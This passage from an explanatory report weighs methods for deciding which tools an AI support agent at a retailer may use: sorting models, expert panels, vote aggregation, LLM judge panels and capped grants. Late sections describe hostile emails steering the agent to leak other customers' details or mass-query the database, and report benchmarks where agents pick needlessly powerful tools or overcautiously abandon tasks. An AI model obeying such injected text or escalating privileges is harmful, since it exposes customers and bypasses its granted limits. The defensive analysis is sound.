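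Refunds have the same weakness. If the retailer graded the reversibility of refunds as 1 until somebody established the daily total, concordance would fall only to 0.75, and refunds would still pass the 0.7 threshold. A threshold of 0.8 seems better for permissions, where one bad grade can be serious. The retailer could instead keep 0.7 and add a veto on reversibility.

Whoever chooses these numbers has to defend them, and asking managers directly for a cut-off is unlikely to produce a useful answer. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, argues that people should instead judge concrete cases. The retailer could ask its managers whether they would approve a tool that has 2s for need, reversibility and reach but exposes every customer's records. If they say no, approval requires a data grade of at least 2. Their answers to similar questions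 would show which groups of criteria are enough for approval.

This works only with a few criteria. Ersek Uyanık calculates that four criteria allow 168 ways to specify which groups of them are enough, and seven allow more than 2.4 trillion. The retailer therefore has another good reason not to add overlapping criteria.

### How many weights would let a request pass

ELECTRE TRI still needs weights, and the retailer's equal weights are a guess. In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which doesn't require anyone to choose weights. SMAA covers all possible weights and identifies those that would favour each option. For sorting, it calculates the share of weights under which a request passes.

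A computer normally estimates this share by trying thousands of random sets of weights. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) explains how to draw them evenly. For four criteria, the program picks three random points between 0 and 1, which divide that interval into four parts, and uses the lengths of the parts as weights.

For the database queries, the retailer can work out the exact answer by hand. Take the additive score with values of 1, 2 and 3, and require a request to score at least as much as a tool with a 2 on everything. The database queries gain a point on reversibility, gain one on reach, lose one on data and tie on need. They pass if

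*w*(reversibility) + *w*(reach) ≥ *w*(data)

The weight for need has dropped out, so only the relative sizes of the other three weights matter. We rescale those three to add up to 1 and call data's share *d*. The queries fail when *d* is more than half.

Every way of dividing the weight among three criteria corresponds to a point in an equilateral triangle. One corner gives all the weight to data. The points where data gets more than half the weight form a smaller triangle at that corner, with sides half as long and therefore a quarter of the area, so the database queries fail for 25% of weights and pass for the other 75%.

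This assumes equal steps between grades. To drop that assumption, let a 1 be worth 0, a 3 be worth 1 and a 2 be worth *m*, which can be anywhere between them. The queries now gain 1 − *m* on reversibility and on reach, and lose *m* on data. They pass if

(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*) ≥ *md*

which simplifies to *d* ≤ 1 − *m*. The triangle of failures now has sides *m* times as long as those of the whole triangle, and *m*² of its area. The share of weights that pass is therefore 1 − *m*².

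Equal steps mean that *m* is 1/2, which gives 75% again. If the retailer has no idea where the middle grade belongs and treats every value of *m* as equally likely, the average of *m*² is 1/3, so the queries pass in two thirds of cases. The same reasoning gives (1 − *m*)² for email:

| Request | Equal steps | Values 0, 3, 4 | Middle grade unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
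| Refunds up to 100 euros | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | 75% | 44% | 67% |
| Email to any address | 25% | 6% | 33% |

A little agreement among the managers can change these figures considerably. With equal steps, if they agree only that data matters most, the database queries pass for 22% of the remaining weights instead of 75%.

Researchers have also combined SMAA with ELECTRE TRI. With a cut-off of 0.7 and no veto, the database queries pass if the weight on data is at most 0.3, as it is in about 66% of possible sets of weights. With the veto, they don't pass under any set of weights.

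The 75% figure measures only how far the verdict depends on the weights, not the probability that the database queries are safe. An attacker who gained access to the tool could copy every customer's records whatever weights the managers preferred.

The figure also depends on the assumed distribution of weights and the list of criteria. The calculation assumes that all weights are equally likely, but Belahcène and colleagues call the choice of distribution arbitrary. If the retailer split reversibility into two criteria, such as the time and the cost of undoing an action, and gave the database queries a 3 for both, the share would rise from 75% to 87.5% without making the tool any safer.

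### What people have used these methods for

Belahcène and colleagues give examples from grading students, rating countries' credit risk and classifying patients before surgery. They cite a review of 164 papers on sorting, in which ELECTRE TRI and its variants were applied most often, in 36 papers. But applications often only illustrate a method, and researchers seldom try different methods on the same problem.

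Medicines may be the closest parallel to agents' tools, because a regulator must also weigh a benefit against several kinds of harm. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* reports tests of SMAA in case studies of three drugs, including warfarin. It describes the results as simple to interpret but says producing them takes more mathematical and computing knowledge.

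*Differentially Private Rankings* combines an outranking method with privacy protection, but it ranks options rather than deciding who may access data. None of these applications concerns AI agents. The arithmetic works for any set of grades, but these applications provide no evidence that using it would improve decisions about tools.

### Objections and replies

Managers may find the original ELECTRE TRI, with its gradual thresholds, hard to understand. A support manager whose request is refused should get a clearer explanation than "your concordance was 0.5". The simpler version can be explained in one sentence: a tool must reach our standard on three criteria out of four, and it must never expose many customers' data.

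The simpler version may not lose much accuracy either. Belahcène and colleagues describe a comparison between a version of ELECTRE TRI without vetoes and two more flexible models on ten real datasets of 120 to 1,728 cases. A program learned each model's settings from examples. One of the more flexible models was often more accurate, but none of the three was best on every dataset. The retailer has far fewer cases, so a complicated model would be even harder to justify.

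Outranking relies on assumptions in its profile, weights, cut-off and veto, and critics can also object that it hides them. Additive scoring has just as many, since it needs a value for each grade as well as weights and a pass mark. ELECTRE TRI's settings are at least easier to turn into questions about real tools. But a manager who wants the database queries could still abuse them by arguing for a cut-off of 0.7 and no veto, both of which would sound reasonable.

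Finally, dominance and outranking leave some pairs of tools incomparable, meaning the method doesn't show which is better. This would be a problem if the retailer could afford only one, but it can usually approve both or neither.

A request can also be incomparable with the profile, in which case the verdict depends on the version of ELECTRE TRI the retailer uses. The pessimistic version, used so far, approves a tool only if it outranks the profile. The optimistic version approves a tool unless the profile clearly outranks it. The database queries don't outrank the profile, because of the veto. But the profile doesn't outrank the queries either, since it is at least as good as them on only two criteria, need and data. The optimistic version would therefore approve the queries despite the veto. For permissions, the retailer should use the pessimistic version. If no veto settles the matter,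 it can run both versions and refer a request to a person when the results differ.

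## Deciding by expert panel

Every method so far requires the retailer to make choices, such as where to set the cut-off in ELECTRE TRI or how much weight to give customers' privacy. One manager can make these choices alone, but a panel of people with different expertise can combine knowledge that no single reviewer has and decide openly how much risk the retailer will accept.

Panels are slow, though. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical trials, allows two weeks to four months to prepare a formal panel and another two to six weeks to run it. Even a much shorter version would be excessive for the order lookup. A panel is easier to justify for a kind of tool the retailer has never used, or one whose mistakes would be severe or permanent. It also helps when managers agree on the facts but not on how much harm is acceptable.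 The panel's answer may then apply to many requests. For example, if it decides how many customers' records any agent may reach, ordinary reviewers can apply that limit for years.

### Who sits on the panel and what they answer

The retailer's panel might include the support manager (who owns the system), a security engineer, the data protection officer and someone from finance. It should also include people the tool would affect, such as a support worker and a customer. According to *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020), groups of 5 to 12 typically improve on individual judgements, and larger groups add little.

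Seniority is a poor guide to who will judge well. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which years of experience and publication records did little to predict accuracy. Panel members don't need to be experts if each knows something relevant, because people with different backgrounds make different errors, which partly cancel out. For instance, the support worker may know how often customers send photographs of someone else's broken vase.

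Jiang and colleagues also recommend experts with no stake in the result, so the support manager should explain the need and help estimate the facts, but not vote on the request.

Like the researchers in the Denver bullet dispute, the panel has to separate questions of fact from questions about acceptable risk. "How many of the next 1,000 refunds will go to customers whose goods were not broken?" is a question of fact, even though nobody knows the answer yet. "Would we accept losing 1,200 euros on those refunds to pay honest customers a day sooner?" is a question about acceptable risk, which security expertise can't settle.

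Anyone with relevant knowledge can help answer the first question. The second should be decided by people with the authority to accept the loss, after they have heard from those who would bear it. The protocols below are for factual questions.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method is the simplest of the three main protocols. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide to health modelling, describes it in four steps:

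1. Each member gives an estimate alone.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates.
3. Members estimate again, for one or more further rounds.
4. The organiser combines the final estimates mathematically.

Panel members never have to meet, so a forceful speaker can't dominate. But a summary of the numbers alone doesn't show why one member's estimate is so different from the rest.

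IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a newer version of Delphi that adds a discussion:

1. **Investigate.** Members look into the question and privately give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best estimate. They then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. Members compare their evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way.
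3. **Estimate.** Members privately answer the four questions again.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

Members don't have to agree at any point. Suppose five of the retailer's people estimate how many of the next 1,000 refunds will go to customers whose goods were not broken:

| Member | First best estimate | Second best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Support manager | 5 | 8 |
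| Support worker | 8 | 10 |
| Data protection officer | 10 | 12 |
| Security engineer | 12 | 15 |
| Finance | 60 | 15 |
| **Average** | **19** | **12** |

In the discussion, the panel learns that the finance colleague counted every refund that staff later correct, including those for the wrong amount. The others had underestimated fraud, so they raise their estimates a little. At up to 100 euros each, 12 mistaken refunds would cost at most 1,200 euros, which is the figure the retailer's decision-makers need.

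Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the IDEA protocol on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked 14 questions about future events, such as the density of starfish on one reef and the number of days with water above 28°C. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. One person is sometimes more accurate than the group, but the researchers cite evidence that that person can rarely be identified beforehand.

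Some of these researchers had helped to develop IDEA, and scientists have monitored the reef for years, whereas a new tool has no such history. The use of IDEA to judge published research is perhaps a closer parallel, because members also have to assess something from its documentation. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has helped groups predict accurately which findings other researchers could reproduce.

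### Cooke's classical model

IDEA usually counts everyone equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes calibration questions, usually 10 to 15.
2. For these and for the real questions, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
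3. The analyst gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores. An expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product.
5. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities for the real questions.

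In symbols, if expert *i* has accuracy *a*ᵢ and information *b*ᵢ, and passes the cut-off, then

*w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ

where the sum covers everyone who passed.

Overconfidence sharply lowers an expert's accuracy score. The range between the first and third values should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges really were 90% reliable would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of missing 7 or more of 10 true answers. Suppose a security engineer scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1.0 for information, a data protection officer 0.3 and 1.5, and a very confident consultant 0.0001 and 3.0. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5, 0.45 and 0.0003. Even without a cut-off, the engineer would get 53% of the weight, the officer 47% and the consultant almost nothing.

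### Does weighting the experts help?

There is good reason to test experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. It is less clear that weighting experts' judgements by their test scores works better than a simple average.

In an earlier comparison, weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same formula and the same questions both to set the weights and to judge the results.

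Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies in which panels of 4 to 21 experts had answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. They weighted the experts by their performance on 80% of each panel's questions and tested the weights on the rest. These weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, down from 32 when Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set and test the weights.

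The first objection still applies to that result, because the methods were compared on accuracy multiplied by information. On the new questions, performance weighting was about twice as informative as equal weighting but about three quarters as accurate. A retailer worried about a permanent leak might reasonably prefer the wider, more accurate ranges from equal weighting.

Other tests found weaker support for performance weights. Robert Clemen found that they did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. These researchers removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest and tested the result on the missing question. Cooke argues that this is unfair to performance weights. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80%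 chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert seems four times as credible, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The method then scores poorly on the missing tail, because it gave tails only a 32% chance.

Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every way of dividing the questions in 62 studies. In 74% of predictions, performance weighting gave a middle estimate closer to the truth than equal weighting did. This partly answers the objection about the formula, because the weights don't depend on distance from the truth. But Colson and Cooke consider an accurate middle estimate a different goal from a reliable range.

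Researchers with less at stake are more cautious. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams and Wilson, 2020) cites three studies suggesting that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Hemming and colleagues added Cooke's weights to the reef study and found that they could improve the estimates, but that nobody could guarantee this in advance. The retailer would do well to start with equal weights, which need no calibration questions.

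### Calibration questions for tools

Some subjects supply calibration questions easily. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before using their forecasts of future ones. Nothing comparable exists for agents' tools, but the retailer could produce some questions itself:

| Calibration question | Source of the answer |
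|---|---|
| Of last year's refunds by human staff, how many did finance later reverse? | Accounts |
| Of 200 hostile test emails next week, how many will make the agent call a tool it shouldn't? | A trial on test accounts |
| Of the agent's next 500 draft replies, how many will mention another customer's order? | Staff who check the drafts |
| How many days will pass before the payment company changes its refund tool? | The supplier's version history |

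Good calibration questions need the same knowledge as the real questions and take the same form. They should be neither easy to guess nor impossible to reason about. Hemming and colleagues prefer predictions to questions about the past, and recommend that at least two people who know the subject check the questions.

Questions about the harms that matter most would still be hard to write. The true answer to "How many mass leaks will this tool cause next year?" is nearly always zero, so a good forecaster would score about the same as someone who always says zero. Questions about refused tools would still go unanswered, and a new version of the agent's model can make last year's answers irrelevant. Someone who is good at predicting the results of test emails may not be good at predicting what real attackers will try.

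The retailer can start with little effort, but if it reviews five tools a year and records one checkable forecast for each, it will need two years to collect ten questions.

### How groups go wrong

A panel is useful only if its members share what they know, and they often don't. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile experiments, in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option, but each member's own information favours a worse one. Suppose all three panel members know that the refund tool has a limit of 100 euros and a reputable supplier, which both count in its favour. Only finance knows that there is no daily limit, only security knows that customers have begun sending faked photographs, and only the support worker knows that recovering money takes far longer than the time given in the record. Each member therefore knows two points for the tool and one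 against, while the panel as a whole knows two for and three against.

In the experiments, groups talk more readily about information everybody already has. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. According to the summary in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, groups often fail to share their members' specialist information and tend to stick with the option most members preferred before the discussion. On the retailer's panel, finance might never mention the daily limit because everyone already seems to agree.

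Asking one member to play devil's advocate against the panel's preferred option can help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the crucial facts are better hidden.

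Members may also defer to a senior colleague or to whoever speaks first. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to identify emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort the scores. Discussion can also change how much risk a group will accept. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* covered 33 articles and found that groups tended overall to take more risk than individuals, although earlier findings had been mixed.

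The retailer can match each of these problems with a step in its procedure:

| Problem | Step that counters it |
|---|---|
| Members repeat what everyone knows | Each member lists facts that others may not know, and the facilitator reads out the lists first |
| Members defend their first preference | The first round asks for estimates and evidence, not a verdict, and one member then argues against the favourite |
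| A senior member or early speaker sways the rest | Members answer privately, and the facilitator shows the answers without names |
| Members give in to the group or drift towards risk | The analyst averages the private second answers, and nobody has to agree |
| Members understand a question differently | The group discusses the wording before the second round |
| Someone is too sure of a guess | Members give a lowest and a highest value before their best estimate |

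These steps should reduce the problems but not remove them, because a member who doesn't realise that a fact matters will leave it off the list.

### When the majorities contradict each other

Once the panel has its estimates, somebody must still decide whether to approve the tool. Suppose the retailer has three reviewers vote on whether the agent may send email to any address. They agree that a tool deserves approval only if the need for it has been shown and its risk is acceptable.

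| Reviewer | Is the need shown? | Is the risk acceptable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Customer representative | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The customer representative thinks writing to customers and couriers would be enough, and so finds that the need for any other address hasn't been shown. Each reviewer is consistent, yet a majority finds that the need has been shown, a majority finds the risk acceptable, and two of the three refuse the request.

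List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court where three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. The court can count votes on each question and derive the verdict from the results, which List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach, or it can count votes on the verdict, which they call the conclusion-driven approach. The defendant loses under the premise-driven approach but wins under the conclusion-driven one.

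A cleverer way of counting won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no voting method can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it also meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of votes in which each voter is consistent.
- It counts every voter equally.
- It treats every question alike, so two questions with the same pattern of votes get the same answer.

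A group therefore has to give something up. It could let a chair settle contradictions, but then members would not have an equal say. It could discuss the request until members' views align, but they may never do so. Or it could accept only answers with a large majority. List and Pettit show that, with three linked questions, requiring a majority of more than two thirds prevents contradictions. In a panel of three, all three members would have to agree, so the panel would reach no decision on the email tool.

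The most practical solution is to treat the questions differently and decide in advance which votes count. As with the weights in a score, anyone who chooses the counting rule after seeing the votes can choose the verdict. For example, a support manager who wanted the email tool could truthfully say that the majority had accepted both the need and the risk.

When approval requires two conditions, counting votes on the verdict is more cautious than counting votes on each condition. If a majority would approve a tool, that same majority has accepted both conditions, so the tool would pass under either rule. But a tool can pass on both conditions and still fail on the verdict. Three reviewers can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways. Both conditions get a majority in 16 of these, but in 6 of those 16, most reviewers would refuse the tool. The retailer should therefore count votes on the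 verdict when a mistake would be permanent, and accept some false refusals.

The drawback is that the panel may refuse a request without a shared reason. In this case, most members accepted the need and most accepted the risk, yet the panel refused. Each reviewer who votes no should write down why, so that the support manager can learn what to change. Here, a tool that can write to fewer addresses could resolve both objections.

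Under this rule, the panel refuses email to any address and would very likely refuse the database queries too. For refunds, the reviewers can judge a loss of up to 1,200 euros per 1,000 payments, but they should wait for the daily total, as the single reviewer did.

### Panels of language models

A panel of language models could answer in minutes. In practice, models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how many a majority vote can remove.

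Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The main test had 1,000 items, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. In two further tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

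Kohli converts the overlap between the models' mistakes into a number of independent votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation *n* cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

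Agreement among the models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine gave the same answer to 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of them. But by the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, well above the models.

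Newer and better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found more overlap among accurate models and among those from the same developer.

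Mixing different kinds of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, the specialised decision model that did well in Beno's test of tool calls. The language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A second decision model showed a similar overlap, though two are too few to judge decision models in general.

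Cooke's approach can help when some models are much worse than others. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used a fifth of the questions from two multiple-choice exams to set each model's weight, and the rest to test the result. A model's weight depends on the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model that gave 90% to each of two correct answers scores 0.90, while one that gave 99% to the first and 1% to the second scores about 0.10, so a single confident mistake greatly lowers the score.

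| Panel and exam | Best single model | Majority vote | Cooke's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.75% | 94.19% | 94.04% |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.77% | 86.99% | 88.03% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.50% | 92.27% | 94.27% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 87.97% | 84.22% | 87.78% |

Weighting the votes made little difference among three similar models. With seven more varied models, weighted voting clearly beat a majority vote, but the best single model still did slightly better on the harder exam. The retailer would also struggle to find ten known answers, far fewer than the thousands that come with exams.

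Groups of models also have trouble with hidden profiles. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, five of them adapted from experiments with people. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), groups built from 15 models often settled on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at sharing it. The retailer can mostly avoid this problem by giving every model the complete record of the tool, which is harder with busy people.

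Before relying on a panel of models, the retailer should test the panel on past requests with known outcomes and compare its results with those of the best single model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim likewise recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method before applying it to new cases. If the panel does no better, the retailer can use one model to look for gaps in the record and spend the time saved asking the finance department about the daily total.

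## Granting less than was asked, and checking it later

The single reviewer and the panel both put the refund tool on hold until somebody finds out the daily total, and most of the methods came out against allowing email to any address. The retailer can still work out how much risk it would accept, find out more, or grant a narrower version of what the support manager requested.

### How likely the harm may be

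Suppose the retailer gives the agent the refund tool for a month. If nothing goes badly wrong, the tool saves 100 euros of staff time, after subtracting occasional mistaken refunds. If a fraudster learns to exploit the agent, the retailer loses 9,900 euros, or 99 refunds of 100 euros. If the retailer refuses the tool, it neither gains nor loses money.

Call the benefit of a sound approval *B*, the loss from a harmful one *L*, and the chance of harm *p*. On average, approving is worth

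(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

This is more than zero, and so better than refusing, if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

In units of 100 euros, *B* is 1 and *L* is 99, so the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

Suppose the security engineer calls such a fraud "unlikely", a grade that covers 0.1% to 4% on the company's scale. At 0.1% the approval gains 90 euros on average, and at 4% it loses 300. The threshold falls inside that range, so the grade isn't precise enough to settle whether to approve.

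The retailer can raise the threshold by capping refunds. If the agent can pay out at most 1,980 euros in the month, a fifth of the earlier loss, *L* falls to 19.8 and the threshold rises to 1/20.8, or 4.8%. This is above the whole range, so the retailer can approve the capped tool without defining "unlikely" more precisely.

| Grant | Threshold | Average value if *p* is 0.1% | Average value if *p* is 4% |
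|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | 1% | +90 euros | −300 euros |
| Capped, same benefit | 4.8% | +98 euros | +17 euros |
| Capped, a fifth of the benefit | 1% | +18 euros | −60 euros |

This result assumes that the cap leaves the benefit unchanged, as the last row shows. That is true only if honest refunds fit under the cap, because staff have to pay any others by hand. If the benefit shrinks by the same proportion as the loss, the threshold returns to 1% and the cap hasn't helped with the decision. Here the benefit can fall by about 17% before a 4% chance of fraud becomes too high again.

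The cap has to cover the month's total, not just each refund.

This is ordinary expected-value arithmetic, and it treats losing 9,900 euros as 99 times as bad as gaining 100 is good. That may be fair for a company that can absorb the loss. It works badly for a leak of the customer database, where the harm falls on other people and nobody can put a convincing number on it. The retailer should therefore keep its hard limit on data and use the threshold only for requests that all its hard limits allow.

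### When finding out more is worth the delay

Instead of capping refunds, the retailer could investigate the risk of fraud. Suppose the engineer thinks the true chance of fraud is equally likely to be 0.1% or 4%. The average is about 2%, so without more information the retailer should refuse the uncapped tool. A perfect investigation would have a 50% chance of showing that the lower figure is right, in which case the retailer would approve the tool and gain 90 euros. The investigation is therefore worth 45 euros on average, and the retailer should skip it if the work and the delay would cost more.

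More generally, if the engineer gives the lower figure a probability of *s*, perfect information is worth the smaller of 90*s* and 300(1 − *s*) euros. This value peaks at about 69 euros, when *s* is 77% and approving and refusing are equally good choices for the retailer. Real investigations are imperfect and so worth less, but an answer that stayed valid for a year of monthly grants could be worth up to twelve times as much.

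With the cap in place, the same investigation has no value, because the retailer would approve the capped tool whether the answer was 0.1% or 4%. Before anyone spends a week on a question, it helps to ask which answer would change the decision. The daily total is worth finding out, because the retailer needs it to choose a cap and the finance department could probably supply it in ten minutes.

A capped grant has another advantage over a refusal, which is that the retailer learns how the tool behaves.

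### Narrower versions of the email and database tools

Spending caps are one of several ways to narrow a grant:

| Limit | Version for the support agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer records | Search returns one customer's order numbers | Customers who write from a new address need a person |
| Fixed recipients | Replies go only to the address on the order | The agent can't answer people who haven't ordered yet |
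| Spending cap | Monthly total for refunds, and never more than the order's price | Staff pay the rest by hand |
| Drafts | Agent writes the message and a colleague sends it | Takes staff time, and a busy colleague may not read it |
| Expiry | Grant ends after a month unless somebody renews it | Work stops if everyone forgets |
| Trial on test data | Agent first works with invented customers | Invented customers may be easier to deal with than real ones |

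The retailer could let the agent email only the customer and a list of couriers. Reach then rises from 1 to 2, but reversibility stays at 1, so the decision table still refers the tool to a person. If the agent only writes drafts, no grade is below 2 and the table allows the tool. With several hundred messages a day, drafting suits only the first few weeks, or unusual messages after that.

Fixed recipients give only partial protection, because the attacker may be a customer. Someone with a real order could hide instructions in an email and receive another customer's details in the reply. The order lookup should therefore show only orders belonging to the person who will get the reply, and the agent should carry nothing over from one customer's conversation to the next. Messages to couriers need a fixed form, or a fraudster could ask the agent to redirect somebody else's parcel.

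The reviewer suggested a database search by customer address. This raises the data grade from 1 to 2, and the decision table would allow it. But if the agent chooses the address, a hostile email could make it run the search for a thousand addresses in turn, so the software should fill in the sender's address instead.

Official advice supports most of these limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend starting an agent with little access and adding more in phases. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and human approval before any high-impact action. They go further by saying organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which could exclude the retailer's refunds altogether if read strictly.

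### How a limit gets lost

Software can turn a narrow written permission into a broad one. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks only that this permission is valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. The retailer should find out which software would refuse a message to the wrong address, then test it by trying to send one.

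Spending limits can also fail when an agent delegates. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent allowed to buy one item passes the job to two helpers, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. The remedy is to keep one shared total and reserve part of it in a single step before each purchase, so that two agents can't both claim the last of the money.

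Retries cause similar trouble, because a refund request that times out may still have gone through. Payment services often recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but after a timeout an agent may change its plan and, for example, split a refund of 80 euros into two of 40. The new requests have different reference numbers, so the customer may receive 160 euros. Capping the total refund for each order at the order's price would limit the damage, provided the total includes payments whose outcome is still unknown.

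### Agents that choose the stronger tool

If the retailer grants the narrow search but leaves full database queries switched on for emergencies, it relies on the agent to choose the narrow search.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this preference with the ToolPrivBench benchmark, which produced the earlier finding that 6 of 11 agents often chose a stronger tool than they needed. Each of its 544 simulated tasks comes with three tools with modest powers and three with much greater ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The modest tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool while it still had a modest one left to try.

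The worst of the 11 models, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9% of tasks, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 more after trying one modest tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably make models less likely to choose needlessly powerful tools. Training one small model to refuse harmful requests cut its score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the share of tasks in which it chose such tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For a second model, that share rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

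Perhaps agents choose badly because nobody tells them how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this in October on eight models with the same 544 tasks. They labelled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In other runs, they told the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, either with or without the labels.

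The labels worked well by the benchmark's own measure. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks in which the agent chose a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels about response times, which are unrelated to power, didn't reduce that share on any model.

But the benchmark stops counting once an agent has tried all three modest tools, even though each would work on a second attempt. With labels alone, most models tried each modest tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. The share of tasks that agents completed without any powerful tool gives a better picture:

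| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude's figures are low mostly because it was cautious. It usually tried each modest tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone did better than the combination.

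These simulations used models that are no longer the newest, and every modest tool failed on its first use, which is harsher than normal working conditions. Still, labels and instructions take little effort to add and are worth including. They don't justify leaving the database queries switched on, because the agent would be most likely to use them when the narrow search failed. When the retailer grants a narrower tool, it should remove the broad one and include some deliberate failures in its trial on test data.

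### Plans and tools that need less access

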